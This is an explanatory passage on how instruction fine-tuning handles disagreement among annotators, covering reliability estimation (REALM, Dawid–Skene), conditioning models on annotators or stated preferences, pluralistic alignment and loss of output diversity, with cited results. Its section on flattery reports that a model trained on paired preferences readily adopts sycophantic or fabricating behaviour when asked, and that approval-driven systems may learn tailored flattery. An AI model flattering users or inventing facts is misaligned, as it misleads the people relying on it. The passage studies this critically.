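These gains are mostly evidence about tasks with a right answer. In a typical GLUE task, the model decides whether one sentence implies another, and the terse and detailed annotators would want the same label even if they explained it differently. Higher accuracy suggests the model handles variation in its training data better, but not that it serves people who want different responses. Alpaca is closer to ordinary use of an assistant, but its machine-written responses contain little direct disagreement between human annotators.

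The preference-shifted variants may be more informative, depending on what shifts. Steering towards one preference should help if only the wording or style of the instructions changes and the right answer stays the same. But if different groups want different answers, the same steering helps the dominant group at the expense of the others, and an average score can hide the loss.

Training with DCPC therefore no longer relies on annotators agreeing, but the correction still moves the model towards a single preference. If inflation answers are split 60, 30 and 10 percent, a complete correction would make the model give detailed answers every time, much as greedy decoding can.

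The dominant preference may also just belong to whoever wrote the most demonstrations, so a developer who wants a particular style would do better to specify it than to infer it from the data.

### Estimating who is reliable

A developer can also keep one target by estimating how far to trust each annotator. The classic method is Dawid and Skene's, which is designed for labels rather than free text. It starts with a rough guess at each item's true label, such as the majority's choice. It then estimates how often each annotator gives each label when the true label is, say, "toxic". It uses these rates to recalculate the probable true labels, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing much.

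The result can differ from the majority label. Suppose that one annotator is right 90 percent of the time and two others 60 percent, and that toxic and harmless comments are equally common. The first calls a comment toxic and the other two call it harmless. If the comment is toxic, the probability of these three labels is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is harmless, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that the comment is toxic is therefore 80 percent.

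This procedure needs several annotators to label the same items because it learns about annotators by comparing their labels. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) avoids that requirement by estimating reliability during fine-tuning, using the model's own predictions for comparison instead of other annotators' labels. It needs only a record of who gave each label.

REALM gives each annotator *i* an expertise value *β*ᵢ between 0 and 1. If there are *K* possible labels and the model gives label *y* a probability of *P*(*y* | *x*) for item *x*, the probability that annotator *i* gives that label is

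*β*ᵢ *P*(*y* | *x*) + (1 − *β*ᵢ) / *K*

In this formula, the annotator follows the model's prediction with probability *β*ᵢ and otherwise picks a label at random. Training adjusts the model and all the expertise values together to maximize the probability of the observed labels. If every *β*ᵢ is 1, this is ordinary fine-tuning with cross-entropy loss.

Suppose there are four labels and the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.7. For an annotator with an expertise of 0.9, the first term is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and the second is 0.1 / 4 = 0.025. The first term makes up 96 percent of the total, so the label is credited to the model's prediction with a probability of 0.96. For an annotator with an expertise of 0.1, the terms are 0.07 and 0.225, and the probability is 0.24. These probabilities also scale the gradients, so the gradient from the first annotator's label is 96 percent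 as large as it would be in ordinary fine-tuning, and the gradient from the second's is 24 percent as large.

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on four datasets with labels from real people and a separate set of reference labels for scoring. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on all the labels, with majority voting, and with Dawid and Skene's method. These are the accuracies, in percent, for a version of the language model Flan-T5 with 250 million parameters:

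| Task | Labels per item | REALM | Ordinary fine-tuning | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | One | 92.4 | 84.7 | – | – |
| Personal attacks | Several | 93.5 | 84.6 | 84.9 | 91.6 |
| Toxicity | One | 67.8 | 63.7 | – | – |
| Toxicity | Several | 73.1 | 70.8 | 66.6 | 69.9 |
| Film reviews | One | 87.0 | 84.2 | – | – |
| Film reviews | Several | 89.3 | 88.2 | 86.7 | 88.6 |
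| Emotions | One | 62.5 | 62.1 | – | – |
| Emotions | Several | 61.5 | 61.3 | 61.6 | 60.6 |

REALM did best on the first three tasks, and this result held with a larger model. Its lead over the next-best method was largest when each item had only one label, which is closest to how most instruction data looks. The fourth dataset, GoEmotions, was a control. Its trained raters were of similar quality, so REALM had little to correct and made almost no difference.

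The first three tests favored REALM, though, because the researchers built each pool from the annotators who agreed most and least with the reference labels. For personal attacks, they used the 150 workers highest in agreement and the 150 lowest, out of about 4,000. An ordinary pool has more people in the middle, so the gains would probably be smaller.

They also simulated annotators for five sets of multiple-choice questions. REALM beat ordinary fine-tuning in 152 of 162 configurations, by an average of 5 points. In the hardest case, one annotator was right 90 percent of the time and two were right 10 percent of the time. The largest model averaged 64 percent with REALM and 47 percent with ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 71 percent when trained on the correct answers. The two poor annotators were unreliable in an unusual way. They did worse than guessing among four options, which would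 be right 25 percent of the time, although the paper calls them "near-random".

This matters most on the two-option questions, where 63 percent of the training labels were wrong. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 26 percent there, well below chance, and REALM scored 76 percent. The two poor annotators would have agreed with each other on 82 percent of questions, so the labels alone favored them. REALM gave more weight to the accurate annotator, most likely because the pretrained model already assigned higher probability to that person's answers. When annotators disagree about style instead of facts, the model's existing tendencies could determine in the same way which annotators get more weight.

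### How a consistent minority looks unreliable

REALM's formula treats each label as either the model's prediction or a random guess. Neither describes an annotator with a firm preference that the model doesn't share, but a random guess can fit that annotator's labels better.

Suppose annotators choose the best of four explanations of inflation: terse, detailed, cautious or humorous. People who always choose the detailed one supply 60 percent of the labels, those who always choose the terse one supply 30 percent, and those who always choose the cautious one supply 10 percent. Nobody chooses the humorous one. As before, ordinary fine-tuning reaches its lowest average loss, 0.90, when the model reproduces these shares.

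REALM can reach a lower loss by giving the detailed explanation a probability of 1 and setting *β* to 1 for the people who chose it and to 0 for everybody else. The other 40 percent of the labels then count as random guesses, each with a probability of ¼, so the average loss is 0.4 × ln 4, or about 0.55. This solution has the lowest loss, but it assigns no expertise to the terse and cautious annotators, who were perfectly consistent and made no mistakes.

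Training can move towards this solution gradually. An annotator's expertise rises when the model gives their label a probability above 1/*K* and falls when the probability is lower. As an annotator's expertise falls, their labels have less effect on the model, which then gives those labels even lower probabilities.

A random guess is less likely to match a fixed preference when there are more options, so with the same shares but seven options, the solution with the lowest loss would also preserve the terse annotators' preference. Preserving the cautious annotators' preference would take 26 options.

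The closest evidence comes from tests in which Ghiasvand and colleagues made the simulated errors follow a rule. Whenever an annotator was wrong, they picked the answer a fixed number of places further down the list. In one version, two annotators were right 90 percent of the time, while the third was right 10 percent of the time and followed such a rule otherwise. REALM still beat ordinary fine-tuning by about one point on average, and the learned expertise values remained informative when errors were systematic. Trusting the third annotator less is right for quiz questions, but the labels would have looked the same if the rule had expressed a preference.

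Some of the real workers may also have been following a rule of their own. For personal attacks, agreement with the reference labels went as low as 9 percent. Guessing between two labels should give about 50 percent agreement, so a worker at 9 percent had either labeled very few comments or was labeling systematically, such as by calling nearly everything an attack. Such a pattern could come from a misread instruction or an unusually strict standard, and a single expertise value can't distinguish the two.

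The researchers say they are targeting differences in reliability, and they contrast this with work that treats disagreement as something to preserve. They also extend REALM to give each annotator a separate expertise value for each task, so a person can count as reliable on one subject and unreliable on another. This would help with a lawyer who knows little economics, but not with an annotator who prefers caution on every subject.

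Dawid and Skene's method can describe a consistent minority more accurately. Its table for a strict annotator could show that this person labels most harmless comments toxic, which distinguishes them from someone who guesses. But the method uses the table to estimate the true label, so it still removes the annotator's standard from the training data. It can also adopt a wrong consensus. In the simulations where two of three annotators were usually wrong and all three labeled every item, it scored 19 percent on one set of science questions, compared with 45 percent for ordinary fine-tuning and 57 percent for REALM.

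*BA-DPO* (2026) also models biases separately from random error, but for comparisons between responses. One version estimates a shared bias for each attribute, such as length or formatting, and each annotator's deviation from it. It can therefore distinguish an annotator who prefers long answers from one who chooses at random, though the aim is still to correct for that preference.

None of this transfers directly to written demonstrations. REALM requires a fixed list of labels, and Ghiasvand and colleagues say that open-ended text would need a replacement for the random guess. "Explain inflation" has so many possible responses that a uniform guess would give any sensible one a probability close to zero, and almost no writer would appear to be guessing. A developer would have to define what an unreliable annotator's writing looks like. If that definition included frequent hedging, the method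 would rate a cautious annotator as unreliable, even if every sentence they wrote was correct.

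## Telling the model whose preference to follow

A developer who wants to keep the cautious annotator's preference can give the model an extra input that identifies whose preference to follow. In ordinary instruction fine-tuning, the model learns *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of response *y* to prompt *x*. Conditioning on the extra input changes this to *p*(*y* | *x*, *a*), where *a* stands for an annotator, a group of people or a stated preference such as "keep it short". The demonstrations and the cross-entropy loss can stay the same.

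### What the extra input changes

In the inflation example (60 percent detailed, 30 percent terse and 10 percent cautious), a model that couldn't tell the annotators apart had an average loss of at least 0.90. If the input includes *a* and each annotator has one fixed answer, the model can give the right answer a probability of 1 every time, and the loss falls to zero. Real annotators vary their own wording, so some loss would remain. In general, the saving is

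*H*(*y* | *x*) − *H*(*y* | *x*, *a*)

where *H* is entropy, the uncertainty left about the response. This difference is the mutual information between the annotator and the response. If all annotators wrote alike, it would be zero and there would be no reason to condition.

The label also helps when each prompt has only one demonstration, because the model can attribute a difference in length to the annotators instead of the subjects. This works only if each annotator writes about a range of subjects.

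A developer who adds *a* to the input can still recover the original mixture by averaging *p*(*y* | *x*, *a*) over annotators, weighted by their shares, or choose other weights, such as a third each. Lowering the temperature also does less harm because it now acts within one annotator's style, so it can remove the cautious annotator's occasional slips while keeping the caution.

The single-target assumption still applies, but separately to each value of *a*. If *a* is a person, the assumption is that this person wants the same kind of answer in every situation. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* that someone who is careful in one situation may take risks in another. A narrower *a*, such as one person's preferences about economics, makes the assumption more plausible but leaves fewer examples to learn from.

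### Three aims for a plural model

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things a developer might want from a model that serves people with different preferences.

With Overton pluralism, the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the ideas that the public considers acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. A response about inflation could set out several accounts of its causes, which would probably please the cautious annotator but would not please the terse one, because a response cannot be both short and long. Overton pluralism therefore suits differences in content better than differences in form. Someone also has to decide which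 answers are reasonable, and a bad decision creates a false balance between strong and weak positions. Earlier systems combined the outputs of several models to cover the range, whereas *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to do it.

With steerable pluralism, the model takes a prompt and an attribute, such as a value, a culture or a school of thought, and responds in a way that faithfully reflects the attribute. Conditioning is the most direct way to do this, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats adapting to a single user as one form of steerable pluralism. Faithfulness is hard to check from the output alone. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which compares models with organisations' decision policies, reports that in one domain, models with similar accuracy differed greatly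 in how well they followed the intended process. A model told to be cautious could add "economists disagree" to every answer without recognising what they disagree about.

With distributional pluralism, the model gives each response as often as a chosen population would. This is useful for simulating a survey, but a person who asks once gets a style sampled at random. The model also gives harmful opinions often if they are common, and a general-purpose assistant has no obvious population to match. Ordinary instruction fine-tuning is closest to this aim, with the annotators as the population.

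The aims can conflict, since a model that always surveys the reasonable answers does not match a population in which most people would give just one. But a conditioned model can serve the second and third aims by following *a* when it is known and drawing it at random when the goal is to represent a population. Spectrum Tuning, a later training method, is also meant to serve both.

### Conditioning on individual annotators

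The first methods of this kind were for labeling tasks. According to Xu and Jurgens, a 2022 model by Davani and colleagues has a separate output layer, or head, for each annotator. The rest of the network is shared and turns a text into a list of numbers, which each head uses to predict its annotator's label. Each head is trained only on its own annotator's labels, so the model can predict different labels for a strict annotator and a lenient one on the same comment.

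This requires a record of who gave each label and enough labels for every head. It becomes unwieldy with thousands of annotators, and it has no head for someone who joins later. Another approach represents annotator *j* as a vector *e*ⱼ and learns one function that combines it with the text's representation *h*:

*p*(*y* | *h*, *e*ⱼ) = softmax(*φ*(*h*, *e*ⱼ))

The softmax turns scores into probabilities. All annotators share the function *φ*, so evidence about one can improve predictions for others.

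Jury learning, introduced by Gordon and colleagues in 2022, adds demographic information to these vectors. The model predicts how individuals would vote, and a developer chooses who sits on the jury. To decide whether a comment is toxic, for example, a developer could fill half the seats with members of the group it mentions. The result still depends on who is on the jury, but the developer chooses them explicitly, whereas a majority vote uses whoever happened to annotate the data.

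*Disagreement Matters* (Weerasooriya, Ororbia and colleagues, 2023) uses annotators' identities to help predict the spread of labels people give an item. Its model, DisCo, takes an item and an annotator's identifier and predicts that annotator's label, the spread of labels on the item and the spread of labels the annotator gives overall. For a new item, DisCo makes a prediction for every annotator in its training data and averages them. It matched the spread of human labels best on three of six datasets, and a method that ignored who gave each label did best on the other three.

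Identities therefore didn't reliably help predict how a population would divide, which is unsurprising because a model can learn *p*(*y* | *x*) without *a*. They are mainly useful for predicting what a particular person would say. By design, DisCo also doesn't account for the possibility that some annotators are unreliable, so it reproduces a careless person's labels along with everyone else's. Weerasooriya and colleagues mention modelling reliability as a possible extension.

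For written responses, a developer could put the annotator's identifier into the prompt and train as usual. But a user who wants a short explanation of inflation has no reason to know that annotator 17 writes short ones. If the prompt instead describes the preference in words, the user can simply ask for a short explanation.

### Preferences in the system message

A system message is text that a developer places before a conversation to tell the model how to behave. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, found that open models often failed to adapt when this message described a user's preferences. They suspected that the training data contained too many generic messages, such as "You are a helpful assistant".

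"Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization" trains a model to follow preferences stated in the system message. Its training data starts from 107 descriptions of values, grouped into style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. For each of about 66,000 instructions from existing datasets, GPT-4 Turbo used these descriptions as examples to generate three sets of preferences, then turned each set into a system message and wrote a response to match. This produced 197,000 training examples. For "Explain inflation", one message might describe a reader who wants a single line, and another might describe a student who needs worked examples.

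Lee and colleagues used the data to fine-tune Mistral 7B, a small open model, and called the result Janus. On 921 combinations of instructions and new system messages, human evaluators judged Janus's response at least as good as the one from GPT-4 in 66 percent of cases, and at least as good as the one from Mistral's own instruction-tuned version in 75 percent.

Another of their experiments comes close to comparing *p*(*y* | *x*) with *p*(*y* | *x*, *a*). They trained one model on the varied responses without the system messages and another on the same responses with them. GPT-4 Turbo gave the first an average of 4.01 out of 5 and the second 4.17, compared with 3.88 for a model trained on generically helpful responses. Telling the model which preference each response served helped modestly. Part of the gain may come from practice with system messages, which were in the test but not in the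 first model's training data.

Janus's scores may also measure general quality as much as fit to the user. The test was supposed to measure how well Janus followed system messages, but its scores fell only slightly when the researchers removed them. Its responses were also longer on average than GPT-4 Turbo's, because the training responses were long.

A more basic difficulty is that human demonstrations usually come without a description of the annotator's preference, *a*, so someone would have to ask the annotator or infer the preference from the text. Every GPT-4 Turbo example had an accurate description because the model started with a preference and wrote a response to fit it.

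### Merging separately trained models

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, trained a separate model for each preference and merged the models a user needed. They used three opposed pairs: simple enough for a schoolchild or suitable only for a PhD student, concise or very informative, and friendly or unfriendly. A user chooses one from each pair, which gives eight combinations. If *θ*₁, *θ*₂ and *θ*₃ are the parameters of the three chosen models, the merged model has the parameters

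*θ* = *w*₁*θ*₁ + *w*₂*θ*₂ + *w*₃*θ*₃

with weights that add up to 1. The attraction is cost. With ten pairs, a developer would train 20 models instead of covering 1,024 combinations.

The researchers started from Tulu-7B, an instruction-tuned model, and used GPT-4 to simulate annotators with each preference. They compared the methods on 50 prompts with all eight combinations. These are average win rates, in percent:

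| Method | GPT-4 as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models, merged | 55.2 | 55.3 |
| One model, reinforcement learning with preferences in the prompt | 52.5 | 58.7 |
| One model, fine-tuned on responses chosen for each preference | 53.0 | 52.2 |
| Preferences in the prompt, no further training | 51.7 | 44.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on general preferences | 43.6 | 46.7 |

The human judgments deserve more weight because GPT-4 had also supplied the training comparisons. In those human judgments, merging worked, but a single model trained to read preferences worked better. Merging was easier to extend, however. To add sassy and sarcastic styles, Jang and colleagues trained two new models. The merged versions beat a fully retrained single model in 59 percent of the comparisons that GPT-4 decided.

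When asked which response was more helpful in general, GPT-4 favoured the model trained on general preferences. The paper treats this as a drawback of personalisation. Part of the difference may come from the question, because a judge that doesn't know the user wanted a one-sentence answer may mark it down for leaving things out.

The experiments never merged two models from the same pair, so they do not show that averaging the concise model with the very informative one would produce a medium-length explanation, or even a coherent one. Each preference also needs its own training run, so someone has to anticipate it.

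### Training on both sides of a disagreement

Preference-Paired Fine-Tuning, the method of Wang and colleagues, uses one model and shows it the same scenario with two opposed preferences, *p*₊ and *p*₋. If *ℓ* is the cross-entropy loss on a response, the loss for a pair is

*λ*₊ *ℓ*(*x*, *p*₊, *y*₊) + *λ*₋ *ℓ*(*x*, *p*₋, *y*₋)

The *λ*s weight the two sides, and the model learns from both in the same update. For a question about inflation, a pair might contain "keep it short" with the terse answer and "give a full account" with the detailed one. Because the prompt is the same for both, the model can predict both answers well only by using the stated preference.

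The researchers had GPT-4o write 4,652 everyday dilemmas about four conflicts: taking or avoiding risk, competing or collaborating, immediate or delayed reward, and intuition or analysis. They trained models on about 1,000 examples and tested whether the models could pick an option that matched a stated preference. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, averaged over the two sides of each conflict:

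| Model | Prompt only | Fine-tuned on one side | Fine-tuned on both sides | Paired fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 55.9 | 60.3 | 79.6 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.0 | 64.5 | 59.8 | 75.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9 | 79.3 | 86.6 | 88.9 |

The averages for one-sided training hide a decline in the model's ability to follow the opposite preference, even when the prompt asked for it. With instructions alone, the smallest model followed the *p*₋ preferences 64 percent of the time. After training only on *p*₊ examples, it followed *p*₊ 85 percent of the time but *p*₋ only 35 percent. This is some of the most direct evidence that training towards a single preference can make it harder for users to get responses they could otherwise have had by asking.

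For two of the three models, most of the improvement came from including both sides with labels, and pairing them in the same update added 2 to 5 points. The third model did worse after ordinary fine-tuning on both sides than without it, and the labels helped only when the two sides were paired. Wang and colleagues also report 96.67 percent accuracy on a second set of questions, but ordinary fine-tuning on both sides scored the same.

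Training on one conflict did not carry over well to the others, so a model that learns to switch between terse and detailed explanations may not learn to be cautious on request. The researchers also acknowledge that many real preferences don't come in opposed pairs.

Wanaskar, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Switchable LLM Alignment via CITA*, condition on an instruction too, but train on comparisons. Each example has an instruction *I*, a prompt *X*, a preferred response *Y*⁺ and a rejected one *Y*⁻, and the order depends on the instruction. Under "be concise", the terse explanation beats the detailed one, and under "teach step by step" it loses. The main part of the loss is

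−log σ(*β*Δ), where Δ = log *p*(*Y*⁺ | *I*, *X*) − log *p*(*Y*⁻ | *I*, *X*)

Here σ is the function that the Bradley–Terry method uses to turn a difference in scores into a probability, and *β* controls how sharply it responds. If the two orders are equally common, a model that ignores *I* does best by giving both responses the same probability, for an average loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, while one that uses *I* can bring the loss close to zero. The full method also penalises the model for moving far from its starting point, which should stop it from learning one instruction at the expense of the rest.

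Wanaskar and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on 300 prompts, each paired with ten instructions such as "neutral", "empathetic", "concise" and "educational", and on four other benchmarks. CITA scored 86.7 percent on a combined measure, against 56.1 percent for direct preference optimization, a standard way to train on comparisons. But the model trained with direct preference optimization responded more strongly to instructions on two of the five tests, including the one with 300 prompts.

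The length test is the most relevant to the terse and detailed annotators. One instruction allowed at most 50 words and the other required at least 200, so the detailed responses should have been at least four times as long. They were only 1.14 times as long with CITA and 1.12 times with the standard method, so the instructions had little effect on length under either method.

### Why not just ask?

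A user who wants a short explanation can ask for one, so the developer may not need to record annotators' identities or train on preferences at all. This argument is strong for capable models. In Lee and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 Turbo scored 4.35 at following system messages, higher than Janus, a model trained specifically for the task. The large gains from special training were in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence of how much the best current models would gain.

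Even then, asking every time is tedious. Lee and colleagues note that ChatGPT lets users save preferences or remembers them from conversations, and an application can insert these into the system message. But a saved preference may conflict with a later request. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave eight models contradictory instructions about format, wording or style in the system message and the user's message. Some models tended to follow the system message, others the user's message, and in others an instruction's position made no difference. A saved request for brevity can therefore have different effects in different products.

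Models may also fail to follow the request. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that training after pretraining gives models a strong helpful-assistant persona that they have difficulty dropping when told to. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) found a related weakness in existing models that score responses, which benefited from a description of the context but did not take full account of it. A developer who trained with such a scorer could reward a long answer when the user had asked for a short one.

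Asking also requires people to know what they want. Someone new to economics may not realise that economists disagree about the causes of inflation, and so would not ask for the cautious version. Many others will state no preference and get the default. A prompt also does not settle disagreements about what other people should receive.

### People with little or no history

If users don't state their preferences, a model has to infer them, often from very little data. InstructGPT's 13,000 training prompts came to about 325 per contractor, and the Aya project collected about 68 examples for each person who registered. An ordinary user may have given no feedback at all.

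Xu and Jurgens report that the most successful models use partial pooling, which combines a person's own record with data about everyone else. Suppose that 30 percent of people prefer terse answers and a new user has chosen them two times out of three. If the model gives the population as much weight as ten choices, it estimates the user's preference for terse answers at (2 + 3) / (3 + 10), or 38 percent. The user's own record counts for more as it grows, so after 67 terse choices out of 100, the estimate would be 64 percent.

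For a user with no history, the model starts with the population's share of each preference, but one reaction can change these probabilities a lot. Suppose the model gives a detailed explanation of inflation and the user asks for a shorter one. If 80 percent of people who prefer terse answers would ask for this, but only 20 percent of those who prefer caution and 5 percent of those who prefer detail would, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the user prefers terse answers from 30 to 83 percent. A reward model can similarly infer users' hidden types from their comparisons. With either method, the model still has to give its first answer without any information about that user.

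*Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025), a dissertation, describes inferring a written "value profile" from a person's past judgments. The profiles kept over 70 percent of the information in those judgments that was useful for prediction. Because a profile is written in plain language, the person it describes can also read and correct it.

Wang and colleagues likewise infer a preference from three past choices and put it into the prompt. Their abstract reports a 44.76 percent improvement from using limited history, but their results give the same number as one model's accuracy at selecting every option that fits a stated preference, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

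### Groups, stereotypes and privacy

Xu and Jurgens find mixed evidence that conditioning on demographic groups helps, so these groups may not be a good substitute for missing history. Gender, race and politics are related to judgments in tasks such as detecting toxic language, but they do not consistently explain differences in less socially charged tasks, such as judging whether two words are similar. The survey also cites work in which moral values influenced judgments of offensiveness more than geography or culture did. In another cited study, models fine-tuned with demographic information seemed to rely more on clues about individual annotators than on general patterns in the groups.

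Even a real difference between groups can be a poor guide to individuals. Suppose half of users are older and half are younger, and 55 percent of the older users and 45 percent of the younger prefer a detailed explanation to a terse one. Giving each group the style its majority prefers satisfies 55 percent of people, compared with 50 percent for giving everyone the same style. The other 45 percent get the wrong style because of their age. Predictions for small groups can also rely on stereotypes when there is little data, so an attempt to represent a minority may misrepresent it.

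Groups based on behaviour seem to work better than demographic groups. Sorensen clustered people by their value profiles and found the clusters far more predictive than the same number of demographic groups. A cluster of people who prefer short answers, for example, can include people of any age. However, placing someone in a cluster requires at least a few of their judgments.

All of this requires personal data, and Xu and Jurgens warn that privacy risks begin when researchers collect it. Removing names gives limited protection, because *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* showed that a classifier can identify who wrote a set of explanations. A model that can imitate someone's preferences has to store similar information. Stated preferences expose less. A user who writes "keep it short" doesn't reveal their age or past conversations, and Jang and colleagues present this control over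 what to disclose as a benefit of their approach.

### When the user prefers flattery

A model that follows preferences well can also follow bad ones. In Wang and colleagues' second set of questions, one pair of preferences contrasts sycophancy, described as being "an agreeable assistant that makes others feel good", with thinking independently and always telling the truth. Another contrasts making things up with careful accuracy. After paired training, Llama 3.1 8B picked the matching answer 98.7 percent of the time for the sides that included flattery and invention, and 94.7 percent for their opposites.

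The result shows that one model can learn both behaviours and keep them apart when the prompt names the one to follow. It doesn't cover systems that infer preferences from people's reactions. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, such a system may treat agreement as their preference, even though few would explicitly ask for it. Tracking each person's approval more closely can then make the flattery more tailored to that person.

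A developer can limit this by restricting what *a* may control. Sorensen and colleagues argue for models that people can steer to many attributes within an acceptable range, and accept that the choice of range is partly arbitrary. In an explanation of inflation, a developer can easily let users control the length, the examples and the assumed background knowledge. A user who wants to hear that a politician they dislike caused all of it is asking the model to change the facts. The cautious annotator's preference falls between these cases, because how much doubt to express is partly a matter of style and partly a claim about the evidence.

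## Training on the range of acceptable responses

A developer who doesn't know which style a user prefers can train the model to cover all the acceptable ones and adapt as it learns more about the user. This helps only if models tuned in the usual way behave as if there were one right response. Instruction fine-tuning doesn't necessarily cause this, because its loss is lowest when the model reproduces the mixture of responses in the data. Most released models have also been through later stages of training, so if one gives a narrow range of responses, we can't tell from them which stage was responsible.

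### Repetition within and between models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues also measured how much models repeat themselves. They had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended queries 50 times, at a temperature of 1. They converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists to score similarity, with 1 for identical responses. In 79 percent of cases, a model's responses to the same query had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82.

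These scores are hard to interpret because any two answers to one prompt share a topic and much of their vocabulary. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity of answers that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of these pairs scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still some repetition, but less than the raw scores suggest.

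It persists in newer models. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for metaphors on 12 topics and found that answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805. When the topic was time, 80.5 percent of responses mentioned a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study compares the models' answers with human answers to the same prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

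Models can also repeat a metaphor without anyone wanting a different one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared models' responses with people's stated choices. In the study, 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose among four responses to everyday prompts. The responses differed in whether they reflected religious tradition or secular reasoning, or in whether they stressed security or personal autonomy. On average, people's choices fell near the middle of these scales, but they varied widely within every country. In English, all 21 models leaned towards secular reasoning and autonomy, and only 41 percent of the people had scores within the models' range.

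Each person saw only about 14 prompts on these values, so chance explains some of the variation among people, but it does not explain why all the models leaned the same way.

This lean also affects the data that developers collect, because annotators usually choose among responses sampled from a model. On average, a set of four sampled responses included a traditional one only 15 percent of the time, so an annotator who wanted one could rarely choose it. When the researchers asked a model to write four responses at once, each reflecting different values, the figure rose to 60 percent. The models could already express these values but seldom did so by default. The researchers then fine-tuned models towards each value. Models tuned on ordinary samples beat the originals about half the time, as they would by chance, while those tuned on the more varied samples won about 70 to 90 percent of the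 time.

Zhang and colleagues used the second method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and the median annotator made 67 comparisons. Researchers can therefore see how opinion divides on a prompt and whether the same people keep disagreeing, which they could not do with InstructGPT's data. However, the dataset contains choices between finished responses, not demonstrations by the annotators.

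### Adapting to examples

A narrow default does little harm if the model adapts when it learns what a user wants. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested whether models adapt this way, using three pretrained models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B) and their developers' instruction-tuned versions. A typical test gave a model one person's answers to several survey questions and asked it to predict the next answer. To do well, the model had to let the examples override its default predictions, an ability the paper calls in-context steerability.

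Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons, raised it in 7 and made no significant difference in 33. Two of the seven improvements were in predicting which chatbot response a person would prefer, which is close to what developers train chat models to do. On eight tests of general capability, where each question had a right answer, the tuned models did better in 8 of 24 comparisons, about the same in 13 and worse in 2. Tuned models can therefore still work out a task from examples, but many have trouble using examples to predict a particular person or an unfamiliar distribution.

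Sorensen and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. Tuning may create expectations too strong for examples to override, it may over-optimize models for tasks with a single right answer, and developers may overfit to particular benchmarks. This comparison cannot confirm the second hypothesis, which is close to the single-target assumption. The comparison also combines all the changes between the pretrained model and the released one, so it does not isolate the effect of instruction fine-tuning.

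### Which stage narrows the output

The developers of Olmo 3, a family of open models, published a checkpoint after each training stage, so the stages can be studied separately. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 responses per prompt from each checkpoint on 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The "Think" version is trained to reason at length before answering, and the "Instruct" version to answer directly. The "RL-Zero" version skips demonstrations and comparisons and goes straight to reinforcement learning, mostly on problems with checkable answers. The table gives the change in variety at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

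| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Training on comparisons | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest loss of variety in both versions that used it, but its effect depended on the data. Two related models wrote all of Think's demonstrations. Instruct started from Think's fine-tuned checkpoint and was then fine-tuned on another 2.2 million examples from a wider set of sources, which restored a median of 40 percent of the lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the recovery to the wider range of sources, though the second dataset also differed in other ways, such as leaving out the reasoning.

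Other models do not show a consistent pattern. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) examined story writing by OLMo 2, an earlier family of open models. It reports that supervised fine-tuning narrowed the 7-billion-parameter model's output by 42.3 percent, and training on comparisons narrowed it by 20.5 percent. For the 13-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning had the smaller effect, at 14.9 percent compared with 25.6 percent for training on comparisons.

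A controlled experiment gives clearer evidence that supervised fine-tuning alone can narrow a model's range of responses. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as an individualist and a collectivist one. Every training example favored the same side. Early in the first pass over the data, the models already chose that side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at giving the other side's answer when prompted for it, even on subjects outside the training data.

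The models mostly failed because they could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view, and seldom because they refused. When the researchers trained them only to identify the matching answer, the models regained much of the lost ability, and their default mostly stayed the same. A developer may therefore be able to keep one default without making the model less adaptable.

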